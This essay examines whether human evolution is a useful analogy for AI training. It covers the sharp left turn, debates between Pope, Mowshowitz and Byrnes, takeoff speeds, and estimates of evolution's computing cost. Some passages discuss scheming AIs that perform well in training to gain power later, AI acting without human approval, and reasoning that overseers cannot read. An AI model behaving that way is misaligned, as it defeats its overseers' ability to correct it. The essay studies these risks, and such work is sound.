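Gradient descent changes a network's weights, the parameters that store what it has learned. Selection changes genomes, which provide instructions for building a brain that will learn what a person comes to know and want. We can match the genome with the weights, because selection changes one and gradient descent changes the other. Or we can match it with the network's architecture (how the developers lay out its parts) and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size), because these are all in place before learning begins. On this second mapping, the connections in a person's brain correspond to the weights, and growing up corresponds to training.

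*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the genome is better matched with the architecture and hyperparameters, because selection produces a type of organism while AI training produces one particular network. No genome could guarantee that every adult would want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their upbringing, so we can learn little from selection's failure to find one. The essay accepts that we could infer from this failure that developers would also fail if they tried to give an AI a goal only by choosing its architecture and hyperparameters, but nobody is trying to do that.

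The meaning of the ice cream example also depends on this choice. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the taste for sweet food as a drive that stopped serving its purpose. A critic of such examples said that evolution produces hyperparameters for minds rather than the minds themselves. On that view, a person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and comes to like it, so she learned to value what rewarded her.

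However, the genome specifies the brain's reward circuits as well as its learning system, and developers likewise specify the rewards for their systems. If we take the reward circuits as the point of comparison, selection corresponds to engineers trying out rewards and keeping the ones that work, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within one life. Cannell uses a similar mapping when he compares evolution with the whole technology industry. We would then learn from the human case what many rounds of design produce, but very little about a single training run.

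### New conditions or a fresh training run

The usual analogy treats the savannah as the training environment and the modern world as the test environment. Pope objects that no one was trained on the savannah and then moved to a city, since modern people learn in modern surroundings from birth. If the brain corresponds to the network, a forager and an office worker are two separate training runs with the same architecture and different data. A difference in their behavior would not show that either had generalized badly.

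The objection is a good one if we match brains with weights. But if we match the genome with the weights, the same genome was exposed to new conditions. So a person's view of what changed mostly follows from her view of what selection trained.

A person who was already an adult when their surroundings changed counts as a single trained system in new conditions on either mapping. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of its first users had grown up without it. Presumably most of them used it for things they already wanted, such as finishing their education or having fewer children. The goals they had learned seem to have carried over well enough, even though the number of births fell. This example doesn't settle the dispute, since optimists can point to the goals and pessimists to the births, but it does distinguish the two, which the story about the savannah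 does not.

AI development involves both kinds of change. A company releases a network, and users put it in situations its training didn't cover. Some months later, the company may train a successor on newer data. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* says Pope compares AI training to a single continuous lifetime, because developers don't keep wiping the weights the way death wipes a brain. Pope uses the same mapping to explain why human abilities jumped and why he doesn't expect a similar jump in AI.

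The table shows how each choice can make humans look like a failure or a success, or remove the test altogether.

| Choice | Humans look like a mismatch if... | Humans look like a match, or no test at all, if... |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | It favours relative frequency, since many people could spread their genes more and choose not to | It favours the number of copies or heritable traits, or has no single target |
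| How to score humans | We look at their aims, or at births compared with the number possible | We look at the total population |
| What the outer process trains | The genome corresponds to the weights, since it did not produce adults who want fitness | The brain corresponds to the weights, since people care about things that rewarded them |
| What changed | One trained system met the modern world | Each person is a fresh training run on modern data |

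### Two imaginary histories

Two thought experiments change the mapping deliberately to see which conclusions survive.

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development, and replaces natural selection with an imagined intelligent designer called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to design humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, then works on their innate drives. She installs a system that detects damage and makes it unpleasant, so that they avoid injury. She puts sensors on the tongue and makes sweetness rewarding, especially when they are hungry, so that they eat sugary food. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings and leaves.

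In Byrnes's analogy, Ev stands for AI programmers, learning within a lifetime stands for AI training, adults stand for the finished systems, and Ev's long absence stands for a future in which AI systems act on their own and invent new technology. He says modern people would surprise her. They care intensely about tattoos and horoscopes, and they satisfy a drive to explore their surroundings by playing video games indoors. Some dislike the appetite she designed and take drugs to suppress it. Although Ev made sensible decisions throughout, she could not have predicted any of this in detail.

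This mapping already meets most of the critics' demands, since it matches the brain with the weights and has an intelligent designer who can foresee problems. It still leads to a worrying conclusion, but that conclusion depends on Ev's departure. She tested people only on the savannah and never came back to see what they did with agriculture, so a critic can reply that AI developers, unlike Ev, will keep monitoring and retraining their systems. Byrnes expects that some AI systems will eventually act without detailed human knowledge or approval. If he is wrong, the story loses much of its force.

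Suppose technology instead stayed frozen while selection continued for a very long time and acted directly on brains rather than on the genomes that build them. People whose desires led them to have few children would leave few successors, and eventually nearly everyone would have many children, even with contraception widely available. A mismatch in behaviour therefore seems to depend on conditions changing faster than the outer process can respond.

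Their aims are harder to predict. People in this world might want descendants for their own sake, or they might have children as a means to something else. An observer who only counted children couldn't tell which. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the AI version of this problem, a "schemer" that performs well in training in order to gain power later. His rough guess is that there is a 25% chance of getting a schemer if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. He also notes that selection can be very strong. If bad goals outnumbered good ones by 2^100 to 1, 100 updates that each eliminated half of the remaining possibilities would be enough to overcome that ratio. But this works only if the bad goals lead to worse scores, and a schemer's goals might not.

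Carlsmith also uses the real human case against arguments suggesting that training will settle on the simplest goal available, even one that has nothing to do with the training. In his toy example, developers train an AI to collect gold coins and it ends up wanting as much hydrogen as possible. He says humans fit this pattern badly, because their goals are related to reproductive fitness in ways we can understand. So even someone who counts humans as a mismatch can use them as evidence that a system's goals will resemble what training rewarded.

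The two stories differ mainly in how closely the outer process supervises the inner one. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how much room an inner process has before the outer process corrects it. Ev leaves enormous slack, and the frozen world leaves much less. In real evolution, a brain could make trillions of learning steps in a lifetime, while selection acted on one noisy result at the end of it, whether the animal had reproduced. A developer who rates each of a system's answers leaves far less slack, but a system that improved itself and chose its own training data could have a great deal.

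A commenter on the essay doubted that the amount of slack would settle the argument. The commenter expected people on Pope's side to concede if they thought there was a lot of slack, but did not expect a small amount to reassure people on Yudkowsky's side, who also question whether developers would be able and willing to use their chances to correct a system.

### What makes a comparison good

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions under which an argument from analogy deserves weight. She pictured an analogy as two columns, one for a familiar case and one for a new case. In her example of sound and light, echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. Reading across the columns gives the similarities, and reading down either column gives the causal relations among its features. Hesse required the causal relations to be of the same kind in both columns,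 and no known difference could affect the features that matter to those relations. Similarities alone can mislead, as when physicists wrongly concluded that light, like other waves, must travel through a material medium.

Paul Bartha asks anyone arguing by analogy to state exactly how the shared features are connected in the familiar case with the feature they want to predict. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would prevent it.

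Selection acted on behaviour and not directly on motives, so any motive that led to good enough behaviour on the savannah could survive. The inference about goals depends on this connection. AI training also scores outputs, so the connection could hold there. Differences such as sex, death and DNA matter only if they affect this connection. Three differences are more serious because they could affect which motives survive: gradient descent adjusts the learner itself, developers can test a system in situations they design for the purpose, and a language model's training data includes text about what its developers want.

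Arguments for the inference about abilities often describe a sequence of events, in which general intelligence appeared and human abilities then spread, without identifying a cause. Yudkowsky's claim that all learners face pressure towards an accurate picture of the world supplies one, so it supports the inference more than the Moon landing does.

How much similarity an argument needs also depends on how general its conclusion is. Byrnes has noted that evolution is a fair example for extremely general statements about every possible learning algorithm, even if it looks odd beside modern methods. A claim about what gradient descent will usually do needs a much closer match between evolution and training.

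#### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstractions

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes an argument about how to choose comparisons for AI, which began on their blogs in 2008. Hanson compared AI with earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons superficial. Hanson replied that every comparison uses an abstraction, which ignores some details and emphasizes others, and that the only question is whether it suits the purpose. For example, a hammer and a mask might have similar texture and colours, which matters when choosing one to hang on a wall but not when judging how hard the hammer is to carry in a tool kit.

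Yudkowsky answered by asking where the abstractions come from. Using an abstraction means drawing a boundary around certain things and expecting them to behave alike. He objected to Hanson's use of "singularity" for both these past jumps and AI, because that choice of word nearly settles the argument in advance. He distinguished between boundaries based on noticing similarities and boundaries based on understanding causes. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know how one of its chemicals disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles. With the second kind of knowledge, we could be right even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. Hanson said that his abstractions came from economists' work on growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

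Both men were partly right about points that apply to the evolutionary precedent. Under Hanson's test, there is no general answer to whether evolution is "really" like AI training, because the answer depends on what we want to predict. Yudkowsky's test requires a reason to put natural selection and gradient descent inside one boundary, and the fact that both can produce intelligence is not sufficient. In 2008, he said there was nothing directly similar to a self-improving AI and described his own comparison between AI and the history of life as "at best good for qualitative predictions". By 2022, he was calling the human case "our one data point" and warning readers against people who gave it little weight. This is not a plain contradiction, because in 2008 he was discussing how fast AI would improve, and in 2022 he was discussing what it would want. But by his own standard, the strength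 of the boundary he drew in 2022 depends on the causal argument behind it.

### Fixing the mapping before the outcome

One way to discipline the choice of mapping is to fix it before looking at the outcome. The human mismatch favoured a mismatch rate of 90% over one of 50% by 1.8 to 1, but only for an arguer who commits to one mapping. Suppose she can instead try four mappings, with independent results, and report whichever one shows a mismatch. She would then find at least one mismatch with probability 0.9999 at the higher rate and 0.9375 at the lower. The ratio falls to 1.07, so her finding barely favours the higher rate. Real mappings overlap, so the evidence would weaken less than this. Searching for a mapping that shows success weakens an optimist's evidence in the same way.

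Anyone choosing a mapping for humans already knows how humans turned out, but we can start with a question about AI and let it determine the mapping. If we want to know whether a network will still pursue what its training rewarded when users put it in unfamiliar situations, the network corresponds to a person's brain, its training to her experience of reward, and the new situations to a change in her circumstances as an adult. Genes and contraception barely matter here. If we want to know whether an industry that keeps the best-performing designs will end up with systems whose goals match its own, evolution is the better comparison, and the genome corresponds to the design. Both questions are reasonable, but it is a mistake to answer one with evidence that bears on the other.

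We should also use the same mapping for abilities and goals. Soares measures abilities by what a whole civilization achieves with its machines, but goals by what individual people want. If we score civilization on both, we get enormous abilities and an enormous population, which is Cannell's success story. If we score individuals on both, we get people who know a good deal more than their ancestors did, have much the same drives and often have fewer children. Abilities and fitness still diverge somewhat in that case, but much less dramatically than when we compare a civilization's abilities with individuals' goals.

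The same test applies to the choice between genome and brain. If the genome is the trained system, the learning ability it builds has coped with physics and computer programming, while the drives it builds now misfire. Abilities generalized and goals didn't, as the sharp left turn requires. If the brain is the trained system, the relevant evidence is how one person changes as she learns more. A woman who studies mathematics at forty does not usually stop loving her children, so her abilities and goals carry over together. The prediction of a sharp left turn is therefore much stronger if the genome is the trained system than if the brain is, and mixing the two mappings hides this difference.

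### Selective use on both sides

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accuses people who use the evolutionary precedent of wanting to "have it both ways": they treat it as an accurate guide to AI training, without qualification, where it supports them, but call it a vivid metaphor when someone points out a flaw. The accusation doesn't fit everyone. Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison only an evocative analogy from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that gradient descent differs from selection but still use the precedent to predict a mismatch. This is consistent if the mismatch follows from features that both processes share, such as scoring only behaviour, but selective if they ignore the differences only because they want that conclusion.

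Critics are selective too. Cannell picks the one measure on which humans score best and dismisses disputes about it as nitpicking. Sotala argues that selection had no constant target, but also suggests that the human case is weak evidence for robust goals in AI. These claims are consistent because he changes the target to the traits that selection favoured and asks whether people still have them. But that change of target did the most to guarantee his optimistic conclusion.

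Mowshowitz argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That objection would be serious if Pope relaxed the standard for cases he liked, and he did rely mainly on human learners, who also differ from AI systems in many ways.

Pope can fairly answer that he ranks comparisons by how closely the mechanism of learning resembles AI training, and that he did not discard evolution altogether as evidence about goals. His claim that it provides no evidence was only about the jump in abilities, whose cause he thinks is known and absent from AI training. Applying his criterion consistently would also mean giving evidence from human lifetimes less weight wherever AI training works differently from a brain.

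## Whether knowing the cause makes the precedent redundant

Pope's reason for setting aside the human jump in abilities, that its cause is known and absent from AI training, is an appeal to what philosophers call screening off. Suppose a house burns down in a street where one firm wired every house. The neighbours now have some reason to worry about their own wiring. If an investigator then finds that lightning struck the house, and that such a strike would have burned down any house, the fire no longer tells them anything about the wiring. Let H be the hypothesis that the wiring is bad, E the fire and C the lightning. C screens off E from H when

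P(H | C, E) = P(H | C)

Once we know the cause was present, learning that the event happened doesn't change our confidence in the hypothesis. For example, if we know that lightning struck a house, a fire there isn't evidence of bad wiring. The lightning would have caused the fire whether the wiring was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

In Pope's argument, E is the sudden rise in human abilities, and H is the hypothesis that outer processes that produce capable learners, including AI training, generally lead to such jumps. The known cause of E is human culture.

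### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope argues that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only selection carries anything over to the next generation, by slightly changing which genes are common. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so the next generation had better material to learn from.

Pope uses rough numbers to estimate how much faster culture accumulates information than selection does. A brain that makes only two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. If people pass on just 1/10,000 of what they learn, about 120,000 updates survive each generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as selection. This treats one brain update as equal to one round of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better at accumulating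 information, but he doesn't measure either. Even if one round of selection equaled a thousand brain updates, culture would still advance about a hundred times as fast.

On this account, human brains improved smoothly, with no sudden jump in their ability to learn, but this mattered little as long as people's learning was lost when they died. Once culture let them pass it on, people could use a huge amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. Pope thinks this leaves nothing else to explain, and so no reason to suppose that learners in general make sudden leaps.

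AI developers discard far less learning than evolution does. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and use small models to choose its settings. To copy evolution, they would have to train a network from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, slightly change its design and start again. Pope doubts that all the tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4 used as much computing power as its final run. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method with an inner and an outer learning loop, which used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

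Developers train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes relatively little because each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each used four times as much, all the earlier models together would have used a third as much as the latest (1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3). Recovering all of that would add a third to the latest model's computing power, whereas culture sped up human progress by a factor of 100,000.

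He concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration.

### The car maker with landmines for hubcaps

Pope illustrates this with engineers trying to build reliable cars. None of their prototypes has exploded, but someone warns that bigger ones will, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns, who fitted armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope thinks other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. They may still have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash data could lead them to put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't help.

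For AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, he says, a developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately create an obvious inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
- give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process;
- let it run without any supervision or intervention.

He considers this a terrible idea even for someone who only wants the most capable system.

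Mowshowitz writes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that we could learn something from EVO-Inc. If major companies used landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market, that would be valuable information about whether companies notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that this assumes EVO-Inc's decisions share causes with other companies' decisions, and he denies that evolution and AI share causes in this way.

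The two are about different hypotheses. Once the neighbours know that lightning caused the fire in their street, the fire is no longer evidence about the wiring, but it may still show them how quickly the fire brigade arrives. The landmines explain why EVO-Inc.'s cars exploded, but not how a company like that came to lead the market. So even if a known cause explains the human jump, whether the precedent is redundant depends on which conclusion about AI someone is drawing from it.

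The example is also persuasive because nobody disputes what landmines do. Pope's account of culture is much more open to dispute.

### Mowshowitz's objections and Pope's answers

Mowshowitz doubts that the three conditions are necessary. It doesn't matter whether anyone creates an inner learner deliberately, and it needn't be a billion times stronger than the outer process if it is better at the relevant tasks. Even where there is supervision, it may fail. Selection has always limited culture to some extent, for instance by keeping celibate religious orders small, but it hasn't kept culture directed at reproduction, and it controls culture less well now that culture changes faster.

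Pope replied that his list described only what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, and that he hadn't meant it to cover every way AI could go wrong. This is a fair defence of the list, but it means that a developer who meets none of the conditions could still build an AI that goes wrong.

Pope thinks AI abilities could still rise quickly in other ways. AI systems might contribute to AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, or they might gather new training data themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, because developers can experiment on weaker systems. He also expects the gains to be less general, because humans became so versatile by steadily widening the range of things they could learn from, a process sometimes called science.

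Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems improving AI training and AI systems seeking out new data are both highly analogous to culture. He compares the first to people working out how to teach others, and the second to people preparing lessons for their children. He points out that agricultural civilization lasted for millennia, industrial civilization for centuries and the information age for decades, and says that a rise to superintelligence within a few years would seem to him "a sharp enough left turn".

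Pope sees little similarity in the first case, because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, and moderate similarity in the second. More importantly, he thinks neither process would eliminate nearly as much waste as culture did. He adds that rapid progress is a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails. Mowshowitz replied that he expects every known alignment method to fail if AI abilities grow enough.

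Pope also accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, but argues that these play different roles in each. For example, in both, a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. This rule predicts that current trends in AI development will continue, but it predicts an extreme jump in human evolution, because culture suddenly allowed a vastly stronger optimizer to contribute to progress. We can therefore learn the rule from human history without learning that AI abilities will jump.

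Mowshowitz eventually accepted part of this. If the human jump was bound to happen, he wrote, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss whatever made it inevitable. But he thinks most people did not find the mechanism obvious before they saw the result. The disagreement is partly about hindsight. Pope says that anyone who knows how wasteful evolution was can "easily predict" the jump, but he worked this out long after it happened. His explanation may well be right, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

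### Whether culture explains the jump

Another critic argues that we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to satisfy the first of Pope's two conditions. Parents of many species pass on information outside their genes, such as through teaching, hormones or helpful microbes. In monkeys, about 10% of neurons in two brain areas respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could let the young copy much of their parents' behaviour. If animals could already pass on much of what they learned, we need another explanation of why they didn't benefit from it as humans did.

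Pope answers that these other channels give each generation a fixed advantage that doesn't build up. Suppose selection adds one unit of useful information per generation and parents teach their young 100 units, but each generation only relearns the same 100. After 10,000 generations, the species has 10,100 units. Human culture, adding 100,000 units a generation, would pass this total within a single generation. Pope thinks culture made the difference because what people learned could accumulate.

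The critic doubts that the other channels are full. He thinks animals could transmit more than they do, and probably don't because the extra learning isn't worth it to them. He suggests that the important change may have been a new kind of process, in which ideas compete and spread across many brains at once. Symbolic language might have been more like a software upgrade than an increase in data, just as a modem lets people send far more information over an old telephone wire. If so, AI systems might also happen to develop a better way to combine what they have already learned, and Pope's comparison of computing budgets would not rule this out.

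Modern humans are unusually good at learning from others, but that doesn't settle the question, because the ability may be a result of culture and not its original cause. Some 10,000 generations of life within a culture have changed our genes. Pope later said that his explanation only requires the wasted learning to have been necessary, and allows many other causes. This makes the explanation easier to defend but gives us less reason to ignore the precedent. If the jump also required some other change, we need to know whether AI could undergo that change too.

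A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that humans seem to have had at least two jumps, one when modern behaviour appeared and another when farming led to complex societies. Culture existed before the second jump, so the start of culture can't be the whole explanation. Pope could say that larger populations and writing let more learning survive. This is plausible, but he would then have to explain why only some improvements in transmission produced sudden jumps.

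### Does AI have two levels after all?

Pope's second condition is that the mechanism doesn't apply to AI. Several critics have looked for parts of AI development that resemble a wasteful outer process shaping a much faster inner one.

What a finished model works out in one conversation disappears when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. A critic noted in 2023 that if you explained something new to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, it wouldn't remember what you had said. Companies run many millions of conversations, so a great deal could be lost this way. However, nobody has shown how much of it would be new. Many users ask similar questions, and the model often only repeats things it learned in training.

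Later models that reason at length are a closer match to evolution. Reinforcement learning, the outer process, trains them to write out long chains of thought before they answer, and that reasoning is the inner process. Someone asked whether very long reasoning on hard problems now meets Pope's three conditions. One answer is that training can adjust the model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot act directly on an animal's thoughts. These models also keep what they learned from human text, including something about human values, while a newborn starts learning from scratch. The first difference could shrink, because developers can choose to reward only the final answer and a model may reason more efficiently in a form that people cannot read.

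The AI industry as a whole might also have two levels. One commenter treats each company's training run as the inner process and the market, in which people copy and fund the methods that do best on standard tests, as the outer process. The outer process is billions of times weaker than the runs it selects, and some companies do little checking until a run is finished. Pope gave two reasons for not worrying about this. He doesn't expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its rivals. He also sees nothing desirable about an AI whose goals match what the industry rewards, such as impressing investors, so he doesn't think we should mind if an AI's goals don't match.

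The commenter thought the first reason missed the point, since a new algorithm could make a training run much better than all earlier ones without a huge increase in computing power. Pope agreed that such jumps were more likely, but said they would come from a different mechanism. Both are right, but the difference in mechanism settles only whether evolution is evidence for those jumps and doesn't make them less likely.

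#### Learning without new data

Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation leaves out part of what culture does. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he divides progress into three parts: generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on top of them. Pope's account covers the first, and by that measure language models are already more like humans than like other animals. The other two can add knowledge without new data. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. When Byrnes wrote this in early 2025, he thought publicly available AI models could not select and build on ideas in this way to any significant degree. If AI systems later gained that ability, they might go through something like the human jump.

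Responding to an earlier version of this objection, Pope argued that a system can teach itself only where it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. It can then generate many attempts, keep the best and learn from them. This works in chess and mathematics, where checking a result is easier than finding one, but he thinks it will usually stop working in fields where nobody has a reliable test of quality, such as military strategy. Byrnes answers that people's judgement improves with practice even without such a test. Another commenter saw no reason to expect a sudden leap in self-teaching, because developers already have crude methods for it and can improve them gradually.

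Someone else accepted Pope's account of humans but thought AI could still get a "boost from culture". Language models read much of what humanity has written, and may at some point understand it well enough to work out which parts are reliable and what to study next. All that text would then suddenly become more useful. If this is right, AI systems have their own store of unused learning in the human writing they already have but don't yet use well. The evolutionary precedent can raise the question of how suddenly that could change, but answering it requires evidence about AI systems.

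### Christiano's explanation

"Takeoff speeds", a 2018 blog post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a different reason to disregard the human jump. Christiano argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for using technology, doing science or building up culture, so we shouldn't be surprised if a few simple changes could make them much better at these things. Selection doesn't favor skills just because they will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if the whole group benefits. When conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, human abilities grew quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve smoothly.

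The "slow takeoff" Christiano expects would not be slow. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

Christiano's explanation is compatible with Pope's. Pope explains why culture made such a large difference once it began to accumulate, and Christiano explains why selection had not produced it earlier. But their reasons for reassurance about AI differ. Pope's would fail if developers were throwing away a huge amount of learning, and Christiano's would fail if developers had overlooked a simple and important ability.

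Richard Ngo examined the second possibility in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He was about 50% confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% confident that people will keep finding all the simple but powerful improvements to AI. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, so if they were independent, these very rough figures would imply a 15% chance that it is right.

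Ngo gives three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He puts a 45% probability on culture being useful to them but not directly selected for, which best fits Christiano's view. He puts 40% on it being of little use until a species has other near-human abilities, and 15% on it being too complex for other animals to acquire.

The 40% possibility would make sudden jumps more likely in AI too. If people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong (1/0.1). At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. Small, steady improvements in copying can therefore produce rapidly growing benefits, even if the outer process has been optimizing for the right thing all along.

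Ngo also doubts that AI researchers will always notice what matters. After Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed the potential of neural networks. He suspects that if we had never seen cultural learning, we wouldn't have predicted that it could greatly improve a chimpanzee's fitness. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought that simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve, and that the real question is whether people would miss the equivalent changes in AI.

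Developers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. They can reward a system for predicting text or passing tests and hope that broader skills follow, as Ngo says they did with OpenAI's GPT-3. Those skills could then change suddenly, since Christiano himself says that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimizing them. So his explanation does not make the human case irrelevant to every ability of an AI system. It implies smooth progress in whatever developers measure and reward, but allows for surprises elsewhere.

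### What partial confidence leaves

Pope's rule applies in full only to someone who is certain of both of its conditions. Suppose instead that a person has a credence of 0.8 that a known cause, absent from AI, accounts for the whole human jump. If it does, the jump is equally probable whether or not sudden jumps are a general feature of outer processes, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If it doesn't, suppose the jump is three times as probable if they are a general feature. With equal baselines, meaning that the jump has the same probability b in both situations if there is no such general feature, the ratio is

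(0.8 × b + 0.2 × 3b) / b = 1.4

Someone who began with even odds should now be about 58% confident in the general feature. She would be 75% confident if she had no explanation, and 50% confident if she were certain of it. If her credence in the explanation is c and the likelihood ratio without it is L, the remaining likelihood ratio is c + (1 − c)L.

| Credence that a known cause, absent from AI, explains everything | Remaining ratio if L = 3 | Remaining ratio if L = 10 |
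|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

The credence has to cover both of Pope's conditions. Someone who is 90% confident in his account of culture, and 90% confident that AI lacks the same mechanism if the account is right, has a credence of only 0.81. Credences in different explanations can also add up. Someone who gives 0.65 to Pope's explanation and 0.15 to Christiano's, treating each as a complete alternative to the other, reaches 0.8. Refuting one of them would leave the precedent stronger than it was before the refutation, but weaker than if no one had offered an explanation.

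The ratio of 1.4 depends on the equal baselines. Pope thinks that his cause made the jump almost certain. If the jump had a probability of 1 if he is right, and otherwise 0.6 with the general feature and 0.2 without it, the ratio falls to 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, because the jump is also evidence for an explanation that made it so likely. But anyone who judges Pope's explanation today already knows that the jump happened. If her credence of 0.8 in the explanation takes this into account, she shouldn't count the jump as evidence for it again, and 1.4 remains about right.

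The inference about goals needs its own credence. Pope makes a similar argument about goals, since he regards modern people as fresh training runs and thinks their mismatch with genetic fitness follows from evolution's two levels. Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting. He says that if goals depend on the details of each training run, developers who keep changing their data and methods may keep getting different goals. Pope finds that objection baffling, because goals have to come from the training data and conditions, and once those are fixed, it doesn't matter who chose them. Both agree that the conditions matter a great deal, but Pope is much more confident that developers can choose good ones. Someone might therefore give 0.8 to Pope's explanation of human abilities and only 0.5 to his explanation of human goals, and with L = 3 the second ratio would be 2.

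## Putting numbers on the comparison

The credences of 0.8 and 0.5 in the last calculation were judgements, because nobody has measured how sharply abilities jump, or how far goals move, when an outer process produces a general learner. Researchers have estimated other quantities in evolution, including how much computation animal brains performed, how much information genes can hold and how many generations selection has acted over. Each of these has a counterpart in AI training, but even an accurate estimate can be irrelevant to how an AI's abilities or goals will generalize.

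### What evolution cost in computation

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. They assumed that the relevant part began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, and that testing each simulated creature would mean simulating its brain, so they counted neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since the ten million or fewer people alive before farming had under 10^18 neurons in total.

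They then needed the cost of simulating one neuron, in floating-point operations (basic sums on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOPS. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The cost per neuron therefore runs from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOPS. Fitting a billion years into a one-year run means going a billion times faster than life:

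lowest: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOPS

highest: 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOPS

Their printed range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be 10^34, because 10^31 implies only a thousandth of an operation per second for each neuron. The corrected figure also fits their conclusion better. They write that even a century of continued hardware progress, at 6.7 years for each tenfold gain, would not close the gap from the 10^16 FLOPS of the fastest supercomputer of the time. But a century at that rate brings about 15 tenfold gains, which is enough to reach 10^31 but falls a thousand times short of 10^34.

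All these figures are rates, but AI developers usually count the total operations in a training run, written FLOP without the final S. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year at 10^34 FLOPS is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, and a year at 10^44 FLOPS is about 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached nearly the same total as the corrected low end by a different method. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOPS, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 operations a second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10^41 FLOP, her "evolution anchor". Her 10^25 is a rate of computation, whereas Shulman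 and Bostrom's 10^25 is a number of neurons.

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She had spent less time on this anchor than on her others, and she expected that people could improve on evolution quite easily, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She did not lower her estimate of the computation, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of very early animals.

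*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other people's criticisms of the figure and adds a new estimate.

| Version of the estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original | 10^41 |
| Adding the cost of a simulated environment, on one critic's figures | Still about 10^41 |
| Allowing for luck that observer selection may hide | Up to 10^47 |
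| Turning all the sunlight the Earth received into computation, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
| The same, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Simulating the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

Much of this spread of twenty orders of magnitude comes from a difference that Ahuja and Schmidt point out between what evolution actually used and what people would need to imitate it on a computer. People would also have to simulate the environment, which evolution already had.

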